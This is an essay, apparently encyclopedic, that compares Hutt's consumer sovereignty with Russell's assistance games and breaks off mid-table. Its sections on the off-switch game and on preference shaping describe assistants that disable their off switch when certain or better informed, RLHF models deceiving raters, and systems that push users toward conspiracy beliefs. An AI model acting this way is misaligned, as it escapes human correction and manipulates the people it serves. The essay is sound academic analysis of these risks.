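# Consumer sovereignty and deference to human preferences in AI alignment

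## What consumer sovereignty means and why Hutt defended it

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' preferences should direct production. The economist William Harold Hutt popularised the term in the 1930s, writing it "consumers' sovereignty", and the idea later became a common assumption in economics. Similarly, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed AI systems whose only aim is to realise human preferences, which the systems do not know at the start and must learn from human behaviour. In both cases, a firm or machine takes its aims from the people it works for. Economists have criticised consumer sovereignty for ninety years. Whether their objections also apply to Russell's proposal depends on what consumer sovereignty means, and people have used the term in several ways.

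Hutt studied at the London School of Economics and spent most of his career in Cape Town. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, traces the idea of consumer sovereignty partly to Hutt's teacher Edwin Cannan, who stressed Adam Smith's remark that consumption is the only purpose of production. By his own later account, Hutt circulated a paper containing the phrase in 1931, published it in 1934, and then devoted a chapter to it in *Economists and the Public* (1936). The phrase puzzled reviewers. One wrote in *The Economic Journal* that he could not understand it, and the economist Jacob Viner would have preferred the familiar "individual" sovereignty. Viner's preference was reasonable, since Desmarais-Tremblay reads Hutt's phrase as a reworking of John Stuart Mill's sovereignty of the individual that replaces the citizen with the consumer.

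### Buying as voting

The comparison behind the phrase is older than the phrase. The American economist Frank Fetter, in *The Principles of Economics* (1905), imagined a man who advertises himself as an orator and charges fifty cents at the door. Everyone who pays votes that he is an orator. Everyone who has the money and stays away votes that he is not. Fetter generalised this in a line that Desmarais-Tremblay quotes: "The market is a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote." (Someone without fifty cents casts no vote either way, a difficulty already present in Fetter's example.)

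The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises adopted this claim in *Socialism*, first published in German in 1922, and described the mechanism that is supposed to make it true. A firm that produces what buyers do not want loses money, and if it carries on, its owners lose the plant to somebody who will use it differently. In *Human Action*, Mises extended the argument to suppliers. Shops buy from whichever suppliers let them meet demand most cheaply, and those suppliers do the same with theirs, so buyers end up setting the prices of land, machines and labour as well as of bread. Mises thought the market was a better democracy than the political kind, because a minority's spending still gets it the goods it wants, while a vote for a losing candidate achieves nothing directly. Publishers therefore print lyric poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers make bread for people on special diets.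 He admitted one exception, monopoly prices, which he called an infringement of the consumers' rule.

### Three claims under one name

Hutt defined consumer sovereignty in 1936 in terms of power. He wrote that the consumer is sovereign when, as a citizen, he "has not delegated to political institutions for authoritarian use" the "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" that he already holds as a buyer. People can hand control over resources to the state, or keep it and exercise it by spending. The definition does not depend on whether the spending makes anyone happier.

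In an article of 1940 Hutt stretched the word "consumer" to cover anyone choosing an end for its own sake. A worker who prefers an afternoon off to an afternoon's wages is, on this usage, consuming leisure. Murray Rothbard, another economist of the Austrian school, objected in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that consumers then rule by definition, whatever happens. Yet Hutt went on to condemn producers who hold back output to raise their prices, as if they had broken the rule. Rothbard accused him of wavering between a necessary fact and an ideal that people can violate. The complaint is a fair one, and the remedy is to pull apart claims that the phrase runs together:

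- Consumers do control what an economy produces. This is a factual claim, true to different degrees in different markets.
- Consumers should control what an economy produces. This is a norm.
- Consumers are the best judges of their own welfare, that is, of how well their lives go for them. This is a claim about people's knowledge of themselves.

None of these claims entails the others. Hutt, for example, accepted the norm but thought that real economies fall well short of it, and he doubted that consumers know what is good for them.

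Consumer sovereignty also differs from freedom of choice, which the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* defines as the principle that every economic unit, such as a household or a firm, should be free to make and carry out all the decisions that bear on its own welfare. Freedom of choice is a rule about means, while consumer sovereignty concerns the end that production serves, and either can exist without the other. A central authority that used questionnaires and votes to find out what people want, and then made it, would provide consumer sovereignty without free choice in a market. An authority that decided for itself what to make, and sold the output at whatever prices would sell all of it, would provide free choice without consumer sovereignty, because shoppers would have no part in selecting the goods on offer. Television paid for by advertising is an intermediate case, because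 viewers choose what to watch while sponsors respond to what viewers buy. By the same reasoning, an AI system that learned people's preferences and acted on them would be closer to the authority with the questionnaires than to a market.

*Pareto optimality*, in the same entry, is a rule for ranking outcomes. Outcome x is better than outcome y if, and only if, at least one person is better off in x and nobody is worse off. Under consumer sovereignty, too, a change is an improvement if one person gains and nobody loses. But if a change makes a hundred million people much better off and one person slightly worse off, the "only if" rules out calling it an improvement. Consumer sovereignty leaves the question open, because it includes no method for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. (*Toward a Definition of Economic Justice* (Thurow, 1973) states the textbook rule with "if" alone,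 which also leaves such cases undecided.) Applying consumer sovereignty to a whole population therefore requires a separate rule for combining people's gains and losses.

### Hutt's case for the norm

Why should consumers have this power? Hutt's reasons, as Desmarais-Tremblay reports them, fall into five steps, though the arrangement is a reconstruction:

1. Liberty is of supreme importance. Hutt presented this openly as an assumption.
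2. People who depend on one another's work cannot all have everything they want, since each person's demand takes up resources that others could use. Something has to restrain those demands.
3. An authority can impose the restraint, or it can arise from the free choices of everybody who buys and sells. Hutt distrusted unions, cartels and industrial lobbies as much as planners, because he thought their interests never fully coincide with the community's.
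4. Restraint by the market is impersonal and impartial. Nobody issues the order, so nobody has good cause to resent it.
5. No economist or philosopher is in a position to pronounce other people's valuations good or bad, so a free society has to tolerate them.

Hutt concluded that society's will is most truly sovereign where consumers hold the most power. He thought rational citizens should accept the result as just if there was equality of opportunity.

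None of the steps in Hutt's argument requires consumers to choose well. He thought that other people shape our tastes, deliberately or by accident, and he was sceptical of persuasive advertising. He deplored the "appalling taste of today" but still concluded that a liberal must put up with "tastes of which we are unable to approve". The economist Joseph Persky, quoted in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought* (Fellner and Spash, 2014), observed that the defence does not assume that consumers are rational or know themselves. This makes it unusually hard to refute by pointing to foolish purchases. John Kenneth Galbraith's later charge that producers create the wants they satisfy would not have surprised Hutt, though it may weaken his argument about dispersed power.

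Commentators disagree about what the argument ultimately rests on. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, holds that Hutt's main concern was political and social stability, and that he valued liberty and tolerance because they let people live together productively. On that reading the argument depends heavily on its fourth step, which is weak because people resent market outcomes even when nobody ordered them. The journalist Douglas Jay's review of the book for The Spectator, *Economists and Society* (1936), repeats from it an 1873 remark by the economist John Elliott Cairnes that a working man who hears that political economy condemns strikes and approves the market rate of wages will naturally turn against political economy. If the argument rests on liberty itself, this resentment does it little damage. Hutt's own statement that the defence rests on the supreme importance of liberty favours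 this second reading, which also makes the argument stronger.

### The welfare reading

Later textbooks kept the term "consumer sovereignty" but defended the idea on different grounds. *Consumer Sovereignty* describes one popular version as misleading: it argues for laissez-faire on the grounds that nobody knows what a consumer wants as well as the consumer does. Welfare economics connected preferences to welfare more directly. Thurow notes that economists assume a person is better off in one state than another if he prefers to be in it. On this assumption, a market that satisfies preferences automatically promotes welfare, and economists can rank policies without judging anyone's tastes.

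Defending consumer sovereignty on the grounds that consumers are the best judges of their own good is convenient, but it makes the argument depend on how well they judge, which Hutt had avoided. Evidence that consumers judge badly then weakens the case for leaving them in charge, and behavioural economists have since collected a good deal of such evidence.

Abba Lerner, a socialist who had moved in the same circle of London economists as Hutt in the 1930s, offered a defence in 1972 that fits neither pattern neatly. His statement of the principle resembles the textbook version, that everybody should have what they prefer whenever nobody else has to give up anything extra. He explained his support for it with a childhood memory, which Econlib (2019) reprints. Lerner had told a teacher that he wanted something, and the teacher replied, "You do not want that." He wrote that he would have minded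 less if she had told him that he could not have it or that it was wicked to want it. He was hurt by "the denial of my personality", and he felt the same irritation when critics dismissed people's preferences as not genuine because advertising had influenced them.

Lerner distinguished three things a person in authority might do: refuse a request, condemn it, or deny that the person making it really wants what they ask for. Only the last angered him. His argument from respect has real force against anyone who claims to speak for another person's "true" wants. It is weaker as evidence about what people want, because the anecdote doesn't rule out that the teacher was right. Lerner's complaint would stand even if the teacher was right, which suggests that he, like Hutt, was not ultimately relying on the consumer's good judgement.

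### If votes are pounds

Hutt's argument needs buying power to be spread widely, since a market in which a few people do most of the spending does not disperse power very far. Hutt knew this. In a 1932 letter to the economist Lionel Robbins, which Desmarais-Tremblay quotes, he hoped to show that competition has all the validity and impartiality of the ballot box, but set aside the unequal distribution of wealth in a parenthetical remark.

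Hutt protested to The Spectator that his book contained a whole chapter on how to attain equality, and that consumers' sovereignty was his attempt to give meaning to the otherwise meaningless words "needs" and "sacrifices". Jay replied in the magazine a week later. He agreed that liberty and freedom of choice are good in themselves, but denied that it benefits the community to let a rich man's five shillings outbid a poor man's one, or to encourage a surgeon to turn away anybody who cannot pay the competitive price. The rich man can offer more for the operation without necessarily needing it more.

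Hutt held that each individual's preferences ought to have equal influence on production, so he had to address the greater spending power of the rich. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, he answered that the poor are many, and that the goods they buy often get cheaper to make per unit as firms produce more. Their numbers would then ensure that the market catered to them, sometimes better than to the rich.

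Suppose, for example, that tooling up to make a radio costs £5,000 and each cheap set then costs 40p to make. Ten thousand poor households will pay £1 each, which brings in £10,000 against costs of £9,000, so the factory goes ahead. A hundred rich households would each pay £20, twenty times as much, for a finer model that needs the same outlay on tooling. That would bring in only £2,000, less than the tooling alone costs, so nobody builds it.

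Jay's surgeon has one free hour. Ten thousand people who each offer a shilling cannot share it, so it goes to the man who offers five. High fees may draw more people into surgery over the years, but training each surgeon does not cost much less when thousands are trained. Hutt's answer therefore covers goods that factories can make in bulk for people with similar tastes. It fails for land, skilled attention, and anything that only a few poor people need, such as treatment for a rare disease. Even where it succeeds, a large group of buyers influences production only through its combined spending. If a tenth of the population does half the spending, it directs roughly half of production, so influence is far from equal.

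Mises gave a different reply in *Human Action*. He conceded that the rich cast more votes, but argued that in a pure market economy they got rich by serving consumers, so earlier voting produced the inequality, and that they can stay rich only by continuing to serve. This does not answer Jay's point, because the earlier votes also had unequal weights and an heir begins with votes that somebody else won. A man's success in selling chocolate might explain why he should run a chocolate factory, but not why his claim on an hour of a surgeon's time should count five times as much as his neighbour's.

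Hutt's better answer was in the policies he supported. Fellner and Spash report that he considered public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes necessary for consumers' sovereignty to work as he intended. Jay, in a hostile review, also attributes the inheritance tax proposal to him. These policies are consistent with Hutt's position, but they make the norm conditional. Where incomes are very unequal, his own standard of equal influence counts against treating market demand as the people's will. More recent defenders accept a similar condition. *Disengaging Liberalism from Rationality* describes how mainstream economists have used consumer sovereignty to defend regulated markets with a "reasonably equal distribution of income".

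The same problem arises wherever economists use money to measure how much people want things. US competition law relies on an economic theory of maximising surplus, which for a buyer is the gap between the most they would pay and the price. Rich people can pay more for the same satisfaction, and Glick, Lozada and Bush (2024) argue in *Antitrust’s Normative Economic Theory Needs a Reboot* that the theory is biased in favour of wealthy individuals and corporations.

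Jay's objection counts against letting money set the weight of each person's preferences, but it does not refute the idea that those preferences should direct production. Without money, the authority with the questionnaires would still have to decide how much each reply should count, and it could not work that out from the replies alone.

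## How an assistance game defers to human preferences

Russell's proposal starts from a complaint about the usual way of building AI systems, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. People are bad at writing down what they want. If a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In the book *Human Compatible* (2019) Russell set out three principles for a different kind of machine, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase:

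1. The machine's only aim is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Information about those preferences comes, in the end, from how people behave.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes preferences as being among "lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Preferring tea to coffee is then shorthand for a comparison between whole futures, which may also differ in other ways, such as how well you sleep. Russell also defines behaviour broadly, to include choices, commands, inaction, permissions, and the objects and social structures that people have made. For example, a fence around a vegetable patch is evidence of what the gardener wants, even if the gardener never says so.

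### The game step by step

The formal version came before the book. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a human and a robot, and later papers call it an assistance game and the robot the assistant. (Russell was one of the authors.) The game has these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
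- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
- a hidden parameter, θ, which encodes what the human wants and which only the human observes;
- a payoff function, which turns the state, both actions and θ into a number that both players receive;
- a prior, meaning the probabilities that both players attach to the possible starting states and values of θ before play begins;
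- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later payoffs count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random. In each round, both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same payoff, and the world moves to its next state. The assistant updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each possible θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted as this person did, then rescaling the results to add up to one. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total of discounted payoffs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's current probabilities, so the assistant can ignore the rest of the history.

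In one example of an assistance game, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The assistant initially treats every θ as equally likely. It expects the human to make two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if θ is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the human makes two staples, the assistant concludes that θ is between 0 and a third, with an average of one sixth. A staple is then worth 5/6 on average, so the assistant makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

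A human who thinks ahead will use the first move to teach the assistant. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But the assistant would respond by making 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. Giving up 0.02 on the first move therefore gains 4.1 on the second. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The shared payoff produces this teaching without a separate goal for it. The assistant cannot take every choice at face value as a revealed preference (a preference inferred from what someone chooses rather than what they say), because the person may be choosing in order to teach it.

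### Why uncertainty produces deference

Deference means letting the human's choice decide what is done, even when the assistant estimates that another choice would be better. The rules of an assistance game do not include deference, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how it can arise, using a game with a single decision. The assistant is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce it and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

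Suppose the assistant thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and that the human knows which. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad.

The assistant's estimate favours acting, but it does better by letting the human decide. The gain over acting at once is 3, the expected harm that the human prevents (0.3 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (here 7) and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (here 3). The gain is never negative, and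 it is positive whenever the assistant thinks both cases are possible.

The assistant chooses to wait, as it chooses any action, because waiting has the highest expected payoff. The human's veto is valuable because it depends on whether the action is good. If a coin flip replaced the human and switched the assistant off half the time regardless, waiting would have an expected payoff of 2, compared with 4 for acting. A related general result in decision theory is that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the off-switch result to a game in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's payoffs from it. If the human is fully rational, the robot again never disables the switch.

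An assistant that defers because it is uncertain also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9. If it is certain, waiting gains nothing, so it will act alone if asking has any downside, such as taking a minute of the human's time. The human must also be good at choosing, and people who make mistakes are a harder case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. An assistant with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide.

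The same paper describes a designer who programs an assistant for an unknown customer, using market research to set the prior. The designer can strengthen the assistant's incentive to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Past a certain point, though, this also makes the assistant less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

### From small games to language models

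For years researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. The human and the assistant share a score, which rises by one point for each block either of them correctly places or removes and falls by one point for each mistake.

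A standard reinforcement learning method did badly here. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. That search requires knowing what will happen after each move and how much the move is worth, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next action, and uses those predictions in its search.

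In simulation, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove other misplaced blocks after they broke one or two similar ones. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work at scale when the goal is a fixed blueprint and the score is a count of blocks, but human preferences over complete futures are a much harder target.

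Two theoretical papers followed in July 2026. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over a long game, the two players' average combined payoff is at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. The guarantee assumes that the assistant sees the payoff after every round, which a real assistant seldom could. It also assumes that preferences may change between rounds but not in response to what the players do, so it does not cover assistants that change what people want.

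Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games that a computer can solve exactly and quickly. Their example also shows how an assistant can fail a person who makes no mistakes. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. The human puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes people act as if they were alone, it expects this move with certainty from a human who wants the first shape and with an even chance from one who wants the second. It therefore raises its estimate from 20 to only 33 per cent, puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human had no way to get the first shape, because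 starting with a block on top would also have ruined it.

The robot can avoid this mistake by expecting the human to teach it. Somebody who wanted the second shape would have shown this by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. The exact solution covers only games in which the human can signal this way without reducing their payoff, and the proof applies in the limit as the human becomes perfectly rational. Still, the example shows that sharing the human's payoff does not make an assistant responsive if it misreads the human's actions. In this game, the human also has no off switch to use if that happens.

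*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to current products. In its method, a language model lists what a user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each interpretation, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In the off-switch example, where asking gains 3, the assistant would ask if the burden on the user were 2 and act alone if it were 4. On simulated household tasks, with preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", the best version satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. The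 users were language models, so it is not yet known how well the method serves real people.

Companies train the language models they deploy quite differently. In the dominant method, as Laidlaw and colleagues described it in 2025, a model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts it to produce responses that human raters prefer. RLHF rewards responses that raters approve of, so a response that fools the rater can score well. It also gives the model little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on what the person actually wants, whatever they think of the result, which removes the incentive to win approval by deception.

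But none of these papers trains a language model by solving an assistance game. The clarification method doesn't change the model's training, and the Minecraft study includes no comparison with a full RLHF system because RLHF didn't fit the task. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a future project that might apply assistance games to chatbots. A written task description would serve as the hidden parameter, one language model would simulate the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the written task, which may not match what actual users prefer.

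### Profit, purchases, money and liberty

Hutt and Russell were writing for different debates, so comparing them is mostly a matter of inference from their definitions.

Mises argued that a baker, who has his own aims, obeys customers only because he would otherwise lose them to competitors. An assistant in Russell's sense obeys because its designers have made the human's payoff its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* compares this with an employer finding incentives for an employee, but notes that the robot, unlike the employee, "has no interests of its own". An assistant with no competitors should therefore serve its user as well as one with many.

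The assistant in the game has no profit motive, but the company that builds it does, and the game gives companies no reason to sell this design rather than one that maximises clicks. Whether they would offer it depends on competition, regulation or conscience, and the old worry about monopoly applies to them.

The signals differ too. A purchase can only express a preference among goods already on sale, and only for somebody who can pay. An assistant can also learn from requests, complaints and refusals, which cost no money, so it can detect wants that no shop has catered for. To interpret these signals, it needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and the robot with the blocks shows what happens when the model is wrong. A baker who sells out of rye bread can bake more without knowing why people bought it, and the takings pay for the flour. Firms can also misread people, but they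 lose money when they do, while an assistant may not notice its mistake.

A market weights people by their spending, but the designers of an assistance game that serves more than one person must choose a rule for weighing them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) lists two familiar rules, maximising the sum of everyone's payoffs and maximising the payoff of whoever does worst. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office. Setting the heating to 18 degrees is worth 10 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and setting it to 21 is worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Ben. An assistant following the first rule would choose 18, because the payoffs add up to 11 rather than 9, while one following the second would choose 21, because Ben does worst at either temperature and gets 4 rather than 1.

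Those numbers already assume a common scale for comparing Ann with Ben. In one version of their game, Fickinger and colleagues rescale everybody's payoffs so that each person's add up to one. This resembles Hutt's hope that each individual would have equal influence on production, and it doesn't involve money. In the office example, rescaling changes the sum rule's choice from 18 degrees, which now scores 0.87, to 21 degrees, which scores 1.13. That seems fair if Ann's numbers were larger only because she is more emphatic. But if she is ill and the cold matters more to her, rescaling has erased a difference that ought to count. Equal totals can therefore understate a sick person's needs, much as Jay complained that money overstates a rich person's, so choosing them is also a moral decision.

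People can also exaggerate their preferences. Under the original sum rule, Ben could get 21 degrees by behaving as if it were worth 10 to him. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Roughly, the only methods of collective choice that never reward misrepresentation are those that allow just two outcomes or leave the choice to one person, and random mixtures of these. The paper's example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Within a day, pranksters taught it to post racist remarks, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

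The proposed remedy for misrepresented preferences is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person behaving. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter has some reason to misrepresent a third of the possible preferences. If the voter's own choice also brings a direct payoff that counts as much as the group's decision, the share falls to a ninth. Prices also discourage exaggeration, because a buyer who pretends to want something badly has to pay for it, but they give the rich more influence. An assistant that ignores money avoids this inequality but has to find another way to discourage exaggeration, because charging people for influence would again favour the rich.

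Hutt's consumer sovereignty and the assistance game differ most in their reasons for deferring to people's preferences. Hutt defended consumers' control on grounds of liberty and dispersed power, so he wanted them to keep it whether or not they used it well. Russell's first principle makes the realisation of preferences the goal, and in the off-switch game human control is valuable because it gives the machine information about those preferences. An assistant that already knew everyone's preferences perfectly could make production follow them while leaving people nothing to decide. In this respect the assistance game is closer to the textbook welfare defence of consumer sovereignty than to Hutt's.

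A defender of assistance games could reply that people often want to make their own decisions, and that this is a preference like any other. Suppose that being asked is worth 1 to the human in the off-switch example. Even an assistant that is certain the action is good then gets 11 from asking and 10 from acting alone, so it defers even without uncertainty. This is a good reply, but the same assistant would override the human whenever it expected to gain more than 1 by doing so. If liberty is of supreme importance, as Hutt assumed, a gain of that size is not enough to justify overriding the human.

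## Whether wants created by the producer should count

In rich societies, firms help to create the wants that they then satisfy. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, argued that this undermines the usual case for producing more. In outline:

1. The usual case for producing more goods is that people urgently want them.
2. A want supports that case only if it arises independently of the production that satisfies it.
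3. As a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants creates more and more of them.
4. So in a rich society the urgency of wants no longer justifies producing more, and nobody can assume that more production makes people better off.

Galbraith called the dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the dependence effect. He did not object to wants because their origins were strange or frivolous. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons come on their own, there is every reason to find him the goods. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might wonder whether to get more goods or get rid of some of the demons.

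Galbraith also compared economists to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full. The comparison shows a weakness in his argument, because the injured pedestrians do need beds, and a want can likewise be urgent whoever created it. But treating the pedestrians at best undoes the harm the doctor caused, and a firm that creates a want and then satisfies it may also leave people no better off than before.

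In the passive form of the dependence effect, emulation, people want what they see others enjoying, as when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one. In the active form, producers create wants through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith thought it significant that producers have to do this, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he wants food.

Emulation and advertising both threaten the claim that more goods make people better off. *A reappraisal of Galbraith's challenge to Consumer Sovereignty* (Chirat, 2020) concludes that Galbraith's theory contradicts the logic of welfare economics. Nobody directs emulation, but producers direct advertising, so advertising also threatens Hutt's argument about power. A producer who could choose what buyers want would take back the control that buyers were supposed to have through their spending.

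### The cajoled monarch and the taste for novels

Frederic Benham, who had studied alongside Hutt, answered Galbraith's point about power twenty years before Galbraith made it. In a 1938 textbook that Desmarais-Tremblay quotes, he wrote that even a monarch's slaves may advise and cajole him, but "he remains a monarch none the less". Similarly, a shopper persuaded by an advertisement could have ignored it. This reply gets weaker as the advisers become more persuasive, because a king who signs whatever his ministers put in front of him rules in name only. It also does not answer Galbraith's claim about welfare, because a king can keep his power without benefiting from the cajoling.

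The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that wants are not unimportant just because people learn them from others. He agreed that people learn almost all their wants this way, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but Hayek did not think this made his taste for Jane Austen less important. Schools deliberately instil a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it.

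This is a good objection to the premise that a want must arise independently of production to count. It weakens less Galbraith's more cautious conclusion, that welfare at a higher level of production "may be the same", because novels show that acquired wants can enrich a life, but not that they always do. Still, to distinguish Austen's novels from the orange squash, Galbraith needs a standard of welfare other than the satisfaction of wants, and it can't be urgency, since nobody needs novels urgently.

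Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he denied that any producer can. All producers try, but each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences, and the consumer still chooses among their offers. Even a consumer who heard from only one producer would see what other people buy.

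Competition of this kind protects people better when they choose between brands than when they choose between kinds of goods. Rival carmakers' advertisements may cancel out when someone is deciding which car to buy, but they all encourage driving. This matters for Galbraith's wider argument that rich societies need more public services rather than more private goods.

### Whether advertising drives spending

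Galbraith's evidence was that spending on advertising rises with spending on production. This would happen if advertising made people buy more, but also if firms set their advertising budgets as a share of sales. To separate these explanations, Richard Ashley, Clive Granger and Richard Schmalensee tested whether past advertising improves forecasts of consumer spending and whether past consumer spending improves forecasts of advertising. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (1980), they reported that they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on total consumption, and that they found some evidence that consumption drives advertising.

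Their result counts against the idea that advertising makes a whole economy want more. It does not prove that advertising has no effect, and national totals cannot show whether advertising moves people from one product to another. According to Econlib, most economists usually side with advertising's defenders, who argue that it promotes competition and makes information cheaper.

Online behavioural advertising, which targets people using records of what they do online, has emerged since 1980. Chirat (2024), in *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society*, argues that it strengthens the dependence effect. Chirat sees the digital platform economy as a mature form of the corporate system Galbraith described.

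### An assistant that can change its user

Neither player in the basic assistance game can alter what the human wants, so the game cannot represent Galbraith's problem. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the open problems. The problem is partly the philosophical one of how a machine should decide for somebody whose preferences change, and partly the practical one of making sure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell thinks that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks already learn to make their users click more predictably. This is preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants, whether or not anyone intends it.

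Suppose a user values an evening of reading at 6 and an evening with a video feed at 2. An assistant can leave these preferences alone, and the user will read, or it can steer the user towards the feed until they value reading at 1 and the feed at 10.

- By the original preferences, leaving the user alone is worth 6 and the change is worth 2.
- By the altered preferences, leaving the user alone is worth 1 and the change is worth 10.

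The same user would reject the change by their original preferences and approve of it by their new ones. An assistant that adds up the user's satisfaction as it occurs will make the change if it plans far enough ahead. For example, the first evening with the feed might be worth 2, because the user's tastes have not yet changed, and each later one 10. Reading and the feed then both total 12 over two evenings, but over three the feed totals 22 and reading 18. Asking permission does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether the assistant asks before or after the change.

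A good teacher can produce the same pattern. Suppose a pupil values an afternoon with a magazine at 3 and one with a novel at 1, and after a year of lessons values them at 2 and 8. The change is again bad by the pupil's original preferences and good by the later ones, yet most people would approve of the teacher. So we can't distinguish Hayek's example from Galbraith's by the numbers alone.

### Which preferences should decide

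*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) models the problem formally. In the model, each action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person rates what happens. The paper calls a case normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The user with the video feed is such a case.

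Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but makes him a believer, and each later one is worth +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is permanent. Roughly, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the long-run average payoff after it can be higher than the best average without it.

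The table compares eight objectives that designers could give a system. It applies each one to thirty evenings of the reading example, assuming the user's tastes would otherwise stay the same.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Verdict on the reading example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has that evening | Change (292 against 180) | Rewards shaping over long periods |
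| Final | Those the user ends up with | Change (300 against 180) | Ignores the original preferences |
| Initial | Those the user starts with | Leave alone (180 against 60) | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the assistant | Leave alone (180 against 60) | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
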